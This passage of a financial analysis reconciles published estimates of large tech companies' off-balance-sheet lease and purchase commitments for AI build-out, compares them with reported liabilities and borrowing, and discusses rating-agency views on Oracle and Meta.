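Meta's total nearly doubled in six months. Its lease figures for June and September are consistent with Sean's calculation that its future leases grew by 27.5% over the quarter.

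Alphabet's supply, energy and content contracts grew even faster, from the $232.7 billion it reported in March to $707.0 billion in June (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). The $800 billion in the table is higher because it uses the broader measure. It comes from Leung's updated five-company total of $2.14 trillion, in which only Alphabet's figures had changed.

The September figures for Alphabet come from AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the company's October earnings call. It gives $924 billion of future purchase commitments "with $152 billion in pre-commencement leases and other obligations". It is unclear whether the $152 billion is part of the $924 billion, but it is probably separate, because otherwise Alphabet's purchase commitments would have fallen since June. The $152 billion may also include something besides leases. The June lease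 figure of $99 billion is calculated from the $152 billion, using Sean's finding that Alphabet's future leases grew by 53.2% in a quarter.

Meta and Alphabet alone had promised about $1.89 trillion by the end of September, or $1.73 trillion if the $152 billion is not additional. Both figures exceed the $1.65 trillion that Nikkei Asia found at all five companies in July.

Microsoft's leases not yet commenced rose by two-thirds in three months, from $196.6 billion in March to $329.1 billion in June. 9fin and Cape Fear Advisors agree on the June figure. Amazon's total for the two categories was growing more slowly when Nikkei Asia made its count. It rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, from $181.1 billion in December 2025.

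Adding Meta's and Microsoft's June increases to Leung's $2.14 trillion gives about $2.48 trillion for mid-2026. This total is probably too low because it still uses March figures for Amazon's purchases and leases and June 2025 figures for Microsoft's purchases.

Cape Fear Advisors' count, which covers the five companies plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, suggests an upper limit. It comes to $1.14 trillion of leases and $1.93 trillion of purchases, or about $2.79 trillion in all without Nvidia's $279 billion of purchases. That sum still includes Broadcom's commitments and Nvidia's leases, but it uses the narrower measure for Alphabet, which leaves out about $90 billion. The five companies' total in mid-2026 was therefore probably between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reports that Moody's reached about $2.8 trillion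 for the same companies in September, including guarantees.

Using each company's latest filing, Sean estimates that the five companies had about $1.304 trillion of leases not yet commenced in the autumn. Adding Meta's and Alphabet's September purchase commitments brings the total to $2.68 trillion. The other three companies had $259 billion of purchase commitments in the original reconstruction. If that amount has not fallen, the latest total is at least $2.9 trillion, or about $2.8 trillion if Alphabet's $924 billion already includes its $152 billion. Microsoft and Amazon have probably increased their commitments since then, so the total could well be above $3 trillion.

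The newest totals may also be less firm than the March ones. Alphabet's March note covered "fixed or minimum guaranteed commitments", but on the October call the company said variable prices and flexible volumes could make its actual spending lower than the $924 billion. Some of the growth since March may therefore be in contracts that let Alphabet buy less.

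## How the total compares with reported debt and with other analysts' counts

Yamada compares $1.65 trillion of hidden debt with roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on the balance sheets. The companies' filings account well for the $1.65 trillion, but Yamada does not say what "debt" covers in the $1.35 trillion. It could mean the five companies' borrowing, their borrowing plus lease liabilities, or their total liabilities. The definition matters more than any detail of the count, because the off-balance-sheet obligations are about a fifth larger than total liabilities but around four times as large as borrowing.

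### What the $1.35 trillion contains

Borrowing alone is far too small to account for the $1.35 trillion. On 31 March 2026, Meta had $58.7 billion of long-term debt (Meta, 2026), Alphabet had $77.5 billion, and Microsoft had $40.3 billion, including $8.8 billion due within a year. Those three companies' debt adds up to $176.5 billion, so Amazon and Oracle would have had to borrow about $1.17 trillion between them to make up the rest.

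Oracle accounts for only a small part of that. Notebookcheck's *Debt of major tech companies hits $1.35 trillion* put Oracle's debt at just over $111 billion in October 2025, and the company raised $43 billion of debt in its whole financial year to May 2026 (Oracle, 2026). Even if all $43 billion came after October, Oracle would have owed about $154 billion, and Amazon would still have had to owe more than $1 trillion.

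The $1.65 trillion total exceeds the five companies' debt even when lease liabilities are counted as debt. Moody's calculated that the companies' $662 billion of leases not yet commenced equalled 113% of their adjusted debt, the agency's own measure, which adds lease liabilities and some smaller items to borrowing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*). That implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion around the end of 2025.

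Later estimates are higher but still well short of $1.35 trillion, even though they cover more companies. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* reports that Morgan Stanley put balance-sheet debt and leases at about $770 billion for seven companies, Nikkei Asia's five plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. In *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*, 董 cites a Wall Street Journal count for nine companies, which implies about $1 trillion of leases and long-term borrowing.

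Leung found that the $1.35 trillion matches the total liabilities of all five companies. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had $656.6 billion of liabilities at the end of March, which would leave about $693 billion for Amazon and Oracle.

Yamada writes that Meta's $420 billion of hidden debt is "nearly triple its recorded debt", which suggests that "recorded debt" means total liabilities. Meta's total liabilities were $151.6 billion, and $420 billion is 2.8 times that. It is 7.2 times Meta's long-term debt, and 4.8 times the sum of that debt and Meta's operating lease liabilities. Zhitong Finance's *1.65 trillion off-sheet bomb!*, a Chinese report on the Nikkei study, gives the ratio as almost 2.8.

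Tom's Hardware probably got its $140 billion figure for Meta's recorded debt by dividing $420 billion by three. If so, the figure is slightly too low, because "nearly triple" implies recorded debt of more than $140 billion.

The $1.35 trillion is therefore almost certainly total liabilities, and the article may call it debt because of a translation problem. In Japanese accounting, 負債 (*fusai*) covers all liabilities, and interest-bearing debt is called 有利子負債. In everyday Japanese, 負債 can also mean debt. If Yamada wrote 負債, the Japanese was correct and the English version should have said "liabilities".

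### A different $1.35 trillion

The figure in Notebookcheck's headline, which also comes from Nikkei Asia, is the interest-bearing debt of about 1,300 technology companies, based on QUICK FactSet data. Notebookcheck reported it in October 2025, nine months before Yamada's article, and said the debt had quadrupled in ten years.

The two figures very probably match by coincidence, though a reader who finds both articles could easily assume that Yamada's is also interest-bearing debt. If it were, five companies would have owed as much in spring 2026 as the whole industry had a few months earlier. Yamada is also unlikely to have reused the old number by mistake, because the ratio for Meta uses that company's total liabilities and Leung's sum for all five companies agrees with Yamada's figure.

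### What the companies owe besides debt

Borrowing makes up little more than a quarter of the liabilities of Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft. Their balance sheets for 31 March 2026 divide up as follows:

| Kind of liability | Three companies ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | 176.5 | 27% |
| Unpaid bills from suppliers | 67.7 | 10% |
| Payments from customers for services not yet delivered | 60.8 | 9% |
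| Income taxes | 60.8 | 9% |
| Operating leases on their own line | 57.7 | 9% |
| Wages, accrued expenses and everything else | 233.0 | 35% |
| Total | 656.6 | 100% |

Customers' advance payments are the least like debt. Microsoft had $53.7 billion of these, which it calls unearned revenue and normally settles by providing software and cloud services. The balance had fallen by $13.6 billion in nine months, from $67.3 billion the previous June, without Microsoft having to repay that money.

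Customer payments could also be substantial at Oracle. In some of its large AI contracts, customers prepay for the GPUs or buy the GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle. These two arrangements accounted for $75 billion of its contracts by June 2026. Any cash Oracle has already received in prepayments adds to its liabilities but reduces how much it has to borrow. Counting that cash as debt would make Oracle look more indebted even though the prepayments reduced its need for loans.

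The last row of the table is large partly because it includes leases. Microsoft recorded $69.0 billion of lease liabilities in June 2025, but the only lease line on its balance sheet came to $17.4 billion. The remaining $51.6 billion was in lines labelled "other", along with many unrelated items, so an analyst who adds up only the lines with "debt" or "lease" in their names would miss it.

Some of the unpaid bills are for the AI build-out. At the end of March, Alphabet owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Those purchases had moved from the commitments in the notes to the liabilities on the balance sheet, so they are part of the $1.35 trillion. Both that figure and the $1.65 trillion therefore include AI spending.

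### The ratio under each definition

The 122% in the headline of Tom's Hardware's article is $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations divided by $1.35 trillion of total liabilities. Most readers will take it as a comparison with borrowing, but calculating that ratio requires an estimate of how much all five companies had borrowed.

One way to estimate the five companies' borrowing without leases is to start from the Moody's report, which put their total lease commitments at $969 billion before discounting. Only the $662 billion of leases that had not commenced can be for data centres "that have yet to be built", although Lichtenberg describes the whole amount that way. The other $307 billion must be for leases already on the balance sheet. Microsoft's recorded lease liabilities were about 80% of its remaining payments, and at that ratio the $307 billion would be recorded as a liability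 of about $246 billion. Subtracting that from $586 billion of adjusted debt leaves about $340 billion of borrowing.

Alphabet's long-term debt then rose by $31.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The five companies had therefore probably borrowed at least $370 billion by the dates Nikkei Asia used. Leung found that borrowing was less than a third of the $1.35 trillion, so the upper limit is about $450 billion.

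| What the $1.65 trillion is compared with | Amount ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Total liabilities | about 1,350 | 1.2 |
| Borrowing and lease liabilities | about 590 to 770 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Borrowing alone | about 370 to 450 | 3.7 to 4.5 |

The range in the middle row runs from Moody's figure to Morgan Stanley's. Moody's figure covers the five companies at a slightly earlier date, while Morgan Stanley's covers those five plus two others at a later date. The true amount for March very probably lies between the two figures.

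Yamada's loose use of "debt" therefore understates the article's contrast. If the article had compared the $1.65 trillion with what the companies had actually borrowed, it could have said that hidden debt was about four times as large as recorded debt. Leung's correction makes recorded debt look much smaller, so future commitments look larger by comparison.

The definition also changes which companies stand out. The next table uses each company's reconstructed commitments, and an asterisk marks a figure that depends on an inferred amount.

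| Company | Total liabilities ($ billion) | Borrowing ($ billion) | Commitments ÷ liabilities | Commitments ÷ borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 151.6 | 58.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Alphabet | 225.2 | 77.5 | 1.8* | 5.3* |
| Microsoft | 279.9 | 40.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Amazon and Oracle | about 693* | about 190 to 270* | 0.7* | 1.8 to 2.5* |

Among the first three companies, Microsoft has the lowest ratio of commitments to liabilities but the highest ratio of commitments to borrowing. It has borrowed little, but large tax bills and customer prepayments add to its liabilities. A high ratio of commitments to borrowing can therefore reflect low debt as well as large commitments.

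Oracle's position is the hardest to see in this table because it shares a row with Amazon. Oracle alone had $273.3 billion of commitments, which was 1.8 to 2.5 times its borrowing if that borrowing was between $111 billion and $154 billion. The ratio is much lower than Microsoft's only because Oracle has borrowed so much more relative to its size. Notebookcheck put Oracle's debt at 4.6 times its shareholders' equity in October 2025, while Microsoft's borrowing in March was about a tenth of its equity.

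Some analysts subtract a company's cash from its debt to get its net debt. At the end of March, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together had $286.3 billion of cash and marketable securities, $109.8 billion more than they had borrowed. Their combined net debt was negative, so a ratio of commitments to net debt would be meaningless.

### Why the two sides are not like for like

Yamada's comparison would be accurate if the $1.35 trillion were called "total liabilities," but it would still compare amounts measured in different ways, because the lease figures very probably include future interest and recorded debt does not.

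An Alphabet bond that pays 6.125% a year and matures in 2126 shows how large the difference can be. For every $100 borrowed, interest comes to about $613 over a century. Alphabet's balance sheet includes roughly the $100 borrowed, but counting the bond the way Nikkei Asia appears to have counted leases would include the full $713 of principal and interest.

Discounting each lease to the day it begins would reduce the $1.65 trillion to between about $1.40 trillion and $1.49 trillion. The reduced figure would exceed total liabilities by 4% to 10%, instead of 22%.

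Discounting everything back to March 2026 could remove the rest of the excess. If the leases begin and the purchase payments fall due after two years on average, and the discount rate is 5%, the obligations would be worth about $1.27 trillion to $1.35 trillion. These assumptions are illustrative, but they show that Yamada's claim that hidden debt exceeds recorded debt depends on adding up future payments at face value. The claim is much stronger if "recorded debt" means borrowing, since no reasonable discount rate would reduce $1.65 trillion to $450 billion.

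A larger share of total liabilities also falls due soon, so they put more pressure on cash in the near term than an equal amount of commitments would. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft classified 45% of their liabilities as current, which generally means due within a year. At Amazon, only 12% of the commitments in the count were due during the rest of 2026.

A smaller mismatch is that the companies will pay cash for servers and rent but will settle part of their recorded liabilities by providing services to customers. An analyst comparing only cash obligations should remove these customer prepayments from the $1.35 trillion. For the three companies with published figures above, that would reduce liabilities by about 9%.

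### Five counts from February to September

Other analysts have published totals between $662 billion and roughly $3 trillion. These totals include different companies and categories. They also come from different dates, which matters more than usual because the commitments were growing quickly.

| Count | Companies | Date of the figures | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | Nikkei Asia's five | End of 2025 | Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion |
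| Nikkei Asia, July | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Mostly March 2026 | Leases not yet commenced and purchase commitments | $1.65 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, August | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Mostly mid-2026 | The same two categories | Roughly $3 trillion |
| Wall Street Journal, August | Morgan Stanley's seven, SpaceX and AMD | Latest filings in August | The same two categories | About $3 trillion |
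| Moody's, September | Nikkei Asia's five | Probably mid-2026 | Leases, purchases and guarantees | About $2.8 trillion |

Moody's February figure is $988 billion lower than Nikkei Asia's, mostly because Moody's left out purchase commitments, which make up $829 billion of the reconstructed total. The remaining $159 billion is the difference between the two lease figures and probably reflects leases that the companies signed in early 2026.

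Nikkei Asia's figures for obligations and debt are both more than twice as large as Moody's, so the two counts don't confirm each other even though their ratios are similar. Moody's found that hidden leases were 113% of adjusted debt, and Nikkei Asia's figures give 122%. Dividing Nikkei Asia's $1.65 trillion of obligations by Moody's adjusted debt gives 282%, and dividing Moody's $662 billion of leases by Nikkei Asia's $1.35 trillion of debt gives 49%.

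### How $1.65 trillion became $3 trillion

Morgan Stanley's total consists of $1.1 trillion of leases at the five companies and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at all seven, according to Axios. These add up to $2.8 trillion, so "roughly $3 trillion" is either generous rounding or includes something that Axios does not list. Using $2.8 trillion, the increase from Nikkei Asia's count is about $1.15 trillion, which has these main parts:

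- Leases at the five companies grew by about $280 billion.
- Purchase commitments at Alphabet and Meta grew by about $490 billion.
- Morgan Stanley included Nvidia, which had about $280 billion of purchase commitments by Cape Fear Advisors' count.
- About $100 billion remains for Broadcom's purchases and for changes at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

About two-thirds of the increase comes from growth at the companies Nikkei Asia had already counted, and about a quarter from adding Nvidia. The remaining $100 billion is too small to interpret because Axios gives Morgan Stanley's figures only to the nearest $100 billion.

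Alphabet contributed more of this growth than any other company. Axios says Alphabet's purchase commitments rose to $707 billion from $72.5 billion "in all of 2025". The $72.5 billion is probably the amount outstanding at the end of 2025, not the value of new contracts signed that year, as the wording suggests. Alphabet reported $232.7 billion in March, so the balance roughly tripled in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

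The calculation understates the growth in Alphabet's commitments by about $100 billion because it mixes two measures. The $707 billion in the company's notes is a narrower measure than the earlier $332.4 billion, which Nikkei Asia seems to have used in its total.

Including Nvidia also adds to the double counting that cloud contracts between the five companies already cause. If Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia for a data centre, and Nvidia orders $3 billion of memory and other components to make them, a seven-company count includes $13 billion, although Microsoft has committed only $10 billion.

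### The Wall Street Journal's count

The Journal published its figures on 18 August. According to 董, it found about $1.2 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments at nine companies. Together, these are five times the roughly $600 billion the companies spent on capital projects in the previous year, and about three times their recorded leases and long-term borrowing.

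Morgan Stanley's roughly $3 trillion is 3.9 times the $770 billion of debt and leases on the seven companies' balance sheets. Both ratios are much higher than Yamada's 1.2, mainly because the recorded debt in them excludes taxes, unpaid bills and customer prepayments. If the five companies' $1.65 trillion is also compared with only borrowing and leases, the ratio was already between 2.1 and 2.8 in spring.

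董 also reports that the nine-company total had grown by about 50% in two months, from about $1.8 trillion. An increase from $1.8 trillion to $3 trillion is 67%. The two-month period is also misleading, because companies publish these figures once a quarter and the growth between the two counts probably reflects about three months of new contracts.

董's article puts Meta's leases not yet commenced at about $347 billion, whereas Meta reported $279.0 billion for June. The higher number is close to Meta's $349.3 billion of purchase commitments, so someone may have confused the two categories. It could also include leases that Meta signed after June.

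Guarantees explain little of the difference between the counts. 董 cites a Bloomberg report from 15 August that put residual value guarantees and similar arrangements at about $70 billion, which is over 2% of a $3 trillion total. Moody's included guarantees in its September count, but its figure was still lower than Morgan Stanley's, mainly because it left out the chip companies.

### The same measure over time

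The cleanest comparison is of leases not yet commenced at the five companies, which several analysts have counted separately. Moody's counted $662 billion at the end of 2025, and Leung counted $821 billion for the spring. Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion in the summer, and Sean estimated $1.304 trillion in the autumn. These obligations almost doubled in about nine months for the same companies and category.

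The ratio of commitments to debt can also change quickly, as it did at Alphabet between March and September. AlphaSense puts Alphabet's long-term debt at $125.1 billion at the end of September, up from $77.5 billion in March. Its commitments grew faster, from about $408 billion to between $924 billion and $1.08 trillion, depending on whether the $924 billion already includes leases. That raised them from 5.3 times long-term debt to between 7.4 and 8.6 times.

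## Whether these obligations should be treated as debt

None of the $1.65 trillion is debt in the ordinary sense, because nobody has lent the five companies that money. It is harder to say whether investors should treat it like debt when judging how much more a company can afford to owe, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. The payments are largely fixed and hard to cancel, they leave the companies less room to act in a downturn, and most of the leases will eventually appear on the balance sheet. These points are broadly true, but they apply much more to the leases than to the chip orders.

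### Fixed payments for things not yet delivered

A company that has promised to pay $100 million of rent every year until 2043 has a fixed annual expense, much like interest on a bond. But a borrower must repay bondholders whatever happens, because they have already handed over their money, while a tenant or buyer owes nothing until the landlord or seller delivers what it promised.

That condition protects a company from suppliers who fail to deliver, but much less from an AI slump, when suppliers would be eager to deliver. Suppose one company borrows $10 billion to buy chips today, and another signs a firm order for $10 billion of chips for delivery next year. If chip prices then fall by 40%, both companies must still pay $10 billion for chips worth $6 billion at most. The order exposes the buyer to falling prices about as much as the loan does.

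However, the company that placed the order receives chips worth $6 billion, so its loss is $4 billion. A count of "hidden debt" includes the bill but not the chips, although both will appear on the company's balance sheet when the chips arrive.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

The $1.65 trillion mixes contracts that a company must honour with others that give it some flexibility. KBRA (2026), a smaller credit-rating agency, warns that such commitments are "not economically uniform". It distinguishes between fixed and debt-like obligations, operating and capacity commitments, and contingent support such as guarantees. Its total for the five companies plus Nvidia and Broadcom is about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. That is at the high end of the published counts, partly because KBRA includes contingent support at its maximum amount.

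A company that cannot cancel a contract may still be able to resell or sublet the capacity. Matt Britzman, an analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that cloud companies were still finding renters for six-year-old A100 chips. SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

But companies are most likely to need to resell capacity in a slump, when it is harder to sell because several of the largest technology companies could be offering spare capacity at the same time. New customers might also commit for much less time than the original lease. PPC Land notes that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, first reported as a multi-year commitment, turned out to be a 180-day lease with a 90-day cancellation provision. A company could not rely on such short contracts to cover 15 years of rent.

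### Less room in a downturn

Leasing also removes a source of emergency cash. In Ranganathan's *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, David Gonzales of Moody's points out that a company cannot sell a leased data centre or pledge it as security for a loan.

Wages and other running costs also use up future cash, and nobody calls them debt, but a company can usually cut them faster than it can get out of these obligations. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs when it cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, and it could not leave a 20-year lease so cheaply.

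Most of the companies still have room to borrow. KBRA found that six of its seven companies had debt, including leases already on the balance sheet, of less than 1.5 times EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). KBRA is concerned that the commitments are using up future borrowing capacity in a way these ratios do not yet reflect.

### What will reach the balance sheet

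The case for treating these obligations as debt is strongest for leases, which make up about half of the $1.65 trillion. Gonzales told Lichtenberg that these leases are "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than missing from it. Rating agencies generally count leases as debt once they begin, so an analyst who includes them earlier is mostly anticipating that change.

Purchase commitments, the other half, become debt only if the company borrows to pay for them. Britzman expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to generate almost $700 billion of operating cash in 2026 and spend just over $600 billion on capital expenditure. If so, they could pay for their chips without borrowing.

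That forecast now looks too optimistic. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at all six of the largest builders (Nikkei Asia's five companies and SpaceX), with no recovery until 2029. The companies will therefore have to pay for some of the chips from savings, new shares or new borrowing. A chip order still isn't debt, but it is now more likely to lead to debt than when the companies had cash left over.

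### How rating agencies count the commitments

In February, Moody's left the $662 billion of future leases out of its measure of the companies' debt. It said it would keep assessing whether to make "debt-like adjustments" as the leases' start dates approached.

S&P seems to go further, adding $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations to Oracle's debt, according to PPC Land. These amounts match those inferred for Oracle in the reconstruction of Nikkei Asia's total, which makes that part of the table more certain.

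But S&P cannot have added the full $273 billion to the debt in its leverage forecast. Oracle already had $129.5 billion of borrowings in May 2026, so adding $273 billion would bring its debt to about $402 billion. S&P expects Oracle's debt to be around 4.5 times its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization in the year to May 2027. At that ratio, $402 billion of debt would require earnings of $89 billion, almost as much as the roughly $90 billion Oracle expects in total revenue. S&P more likely counts each lease as debt when it begins, and uses the $273 billion to judge where leverage is heading.

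Oracle's borrowings were about 4.3 times its EBITDA in fiscal 2026. Adding all its commitments would raise the ratio to about 13, but that would compare rent on buildings that have not opened with earnings only from those already open. If the new sites attract customers, EBITDA will rise as the rent begins. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by forecasting debt and earnings for the same future year.

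The choice of method can change the conclusion about a company. In *AI Patient Zero*, a highly critical essay on Oracle, Dubitsky (2026) puts the company's "real" leverage at 9.3 and argues that its rating is six notches too high.

### The latest ratings of Oracle and Meta

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades down to BBB- at S&P and Fitch, or Baa3 at Moody's, are investment grade, and anything lower is called junk. The outlook indicates which way the agency thinks the rating may move.

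| Company | Agency | Latest action, 2026 | Rating | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | S&P | 9 July | BBB-, cut from BBB | Stable |
| Oracle | Moody's | 2 November | Baa2, unchanged | Negative |
| Oracle | Fitch | 2 November | BBB, unchanged | Stable |
| Meta | S&P | 30 October | AA-, unchanged | Negative, previously stable |

S&P's cut left Oracle one notch above junk. The agency admitted it had underestimated how much the AI business would cost. It had forecast $60 billion of capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, but Oracle had told investors to expect $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P analyst Andrew Chang expects leverage to peak at 4.4, according to Ranganathan. S&P could downgrade Oracle again if leverage stays above 4.5.

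Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle one notch higher than S&P does. Moody's says its negative outlook reflects the cost of the build-out, uncertain financing and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI, as 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reports. Moody's thinks the whole project could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased sites. Fitch is more confident; it considers Oracle's financial flexibility ample and expects clearly positive free cash flow in fiscal 2029, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026).

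Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P has been too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, notes that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise by 412% from 2022 to 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%. For both forecasts to be right, Oracle's average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter. That seems unlikely, because Oracle paid about 0.7 percentage points more on long-term bonds in February 2026 than on similar bonds five months earlier.

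But the gap does not prove that S&P made a mistake. A year's interest depends on the average debt during the year, which is lower than the year-end figure when debt is growing quickly. Companies can also add some interest to the cost of buildings under construction instead of reporting it as an expense. Koharki's other objection is harder to answer. S&P said on a call in July that Oracle's credit measures were not currently investment grade, but "we are still giving the company time to prove their business case". The rating therefore depends heavily on earnings that Oracle has yet to make.

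Investors are less patient. Ranganathan reports that insuring Oracle's debt against default cost 2.15% a year in the summer, the most in 18 years, compared with about 0.8% for its peers. Dubitsky reports that the cost had risen to around 3% by 12 November.

Meta's rating is much higher, but future leases put it at risk too. S&P put Meta's leverage at about 0.1 in 2025 and expects it to exceed 1.0, the limit for an AA- rating, as early as 2027. *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives a forecast of 1.3 by 2028 and attributes most of the risk to long data-centre leases, which S&P counts like debt. S&P has warned about Meta's rating largely because of obligations that are not yet on its balance sheet.

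### Shadow borrowing and how stress could spread

In March 2026, BIS economists writing about "shadow borrowing" called obligations that arise from borrowing through special-purpose vehicles, as at Hyperion, "economically akin to debt". That description does not fit a standard chip order, which can be placed without anyone borrowing on the buyer's behalf. Their argument therefore supports treating some leases and guarantees as debt, but not the whole $1.65 trillion. The economists were giving their own views, not those of the BIS.

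The economists worry that these vehicles connect technology companies to lenders who may run into trouble at the same time. Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the vehicles' debt, and banks provide funding lines. They identify three ways a shock could spread: a vehicle might be unable to refinance, private lenders might retreat, or guarantees might fall due.

Suppose a vehicle has $10 billion of loans to refinance in 2031, and demand for AI falls in 2030. Private credit funds that lent freely during the boom now want higher interest or refuse to lend at all. The vehicle borrows more from its bank credit lines, so the banks have more money at risk as the data centre loses value. If the tenant then decides to leave, it may have to pay out on its guarantee while its own AI business is also weak. Funds and insurers that lose money on this site may lend less to other borrowers, including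 sites with good tenants.

The economists say only that the vehicles could create such channels. 金融界, summarising Yamada's article, attributes to them the stronger warning that stalled data-centre projects could rapidly spread worries about AI across the whole market.

Ranganathan reports that Oracle's credit rating already affects the funding of a Michigan data-centre campus with $14 billion of debt and the interest rate on a separate $10 billion credit line. A downgrade could therefore make borrowing more expensive, including some that is not on Oracle's balance sheet. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. Ordinary bond investors are also exposed. JPMorgan calculated that AI and data-centre companies made up 14.5% of its index of investment-grade bonds, according to City AM.

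### Does the backlog cover the obligations?

The companies' main defence in Yamada's article is that future revenue will cover what they have promised to pay. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had about $1.45 trillion of backlog at the end of March, about one and a half times their combined commitments, which the reconstruction puts at about $957 billion.

But backlog is revenue, not profit, and the three companies must also pay for staff, electricity and equipment that are not in the $957 billion. If those costs took more than about a third of the revenue, the rest would not cover the commitments. The backlog does not have to cover them all, though, because the companies can also use money from search advertising, software and online shopping, and some of the commitments are for those businesses.

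Backlog, like the commitments, is mostly off the balance sheet because neither side has yet done what the contract requires. An investor who counts backlog as money in hand should therefore be willing to count the commitments as money owed. Nikkei Asia's total includes only outgoing payments, while the companies cite only incoming ones in their defence.

Oracle's leases also last much longer than its customer contracts, at 15 to 19 years compared with up to five. Chang calls this mismatch an "absolutely key risk". If Oracle signed a 15-year lease at $100 million a year and rented out all the capacity for the first five years, it would still owe $1 billion of rent when the customer's contract ended. Cape Fear Advisors found that Oracle acknowledges the problem in its annual report, which says that lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts".

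### How much depends on OpenAI

S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, or roughly $320 billion. Oracle does not give that figure or name the customers in the backlog in its filings, but it reports that no customer made up 10% or more of revenue in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026.

Cape Fear Advisors explains that companies must disclose large customers based on past revenue, but can report their backlog as a single total. They therefore don't have to disclose a customer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars but has paid little so far. This is a serious gap in disclosure when a company uses its backlog to justify its spending.

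Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares fell by 12% after it disclosed that 45% of its "future cloud growth" was tied to OpenAI. The phrase very probably refers to Microsoft's backlog. If so, two of the five companies each expect almost half of their contracted revenue to come from OpenAI, and its failure would hurt both at once.

*Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) lists Meta, another of the five companies, as a major Oracle customer, alongside OpenAI and xAI. Part of Oracle's backlog therefore probably also appears as a commitment in the notes to Meta's financial statements. Oracle can rely on Meta's payments to help cover its rent because Meta is able to pay, but those payments bring no new money into the group of five.

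OpenAI's ability to pay depends partly on continued investment. City AM reports that credit agencies do not expect it to become profitable until later in the decade. In the autumn, OpenAI reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending*). S&P warns that demand for computing could fall if leading AI developers cannot raise outside money or if they stop subsidising their customers.

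Some of that money comes from the developers' own suppliers. Nvidia has invested in its own hardware customers, and investors had expected it to put $100 billion into OpenAI, although the amount may be smaller. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on cloud services, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia chips. The cloud company has collected $10 billion of its backlog and Nvidia has made $6 billion of sales, but none of the money has come from people who use the developer's AI.

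These contracts are still real, because the cloud company receives cash and Nvidia loses its investment if the developer fails. Start-ups often spend investors' money for years before their customers pay enough to replace it. But a backlog that depends on investors is weaker cover than one that depends on customers' own revenue, because investors can stop funding quickly when they lose confidence.

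### Oracle and Meta if demand falls short

Oracle and Meta have both promised to pay far more than they have borrowed, but they expect the money to come from different sources. Oracle is building mainly for outside customers, while Meta builds mostly for its own use and earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026).

| $ billion | Oracle | Meta |
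|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced and purchase commitments | 273.3 (May) | 628.3 (June) |
| Borrowing | 129.5 (May) | 83.7 (June) |
| Cash and marketable securities | more than 37 (reported in November) | 90.3 (June) |
| Operating cash in a recent quarter | 23 (to August) | 31.9 (to June) |
| Free cash flow in the same quarter | −5 | 0.8 |

In fiscal 2026, Oracle generated $32.0 billion of operating cash and spent $55.7 billion on capital projects. It covered the shortfall with $54.4 billion raised from lenders and investors, which left it with more cash than it had at the start of the year. Its commitments equal about eight and a half years of operating cash at the fiscal 2026 rate. Meta's commitments equal about five years of operating cash at its rate in the first half of 2026.

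Oracle (2026) has since reported $23 billion of operating cash for June to August, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and a backlog of $664 billion. Based on the full year to August, its commitments equal about six years of operating cash, close to Meta's figure. Some of the cash from June to August probably came from customers paying in advance, so Oracle may not be able to generate as much every quarter. It also sold $20 billion of new shares during the quarter.

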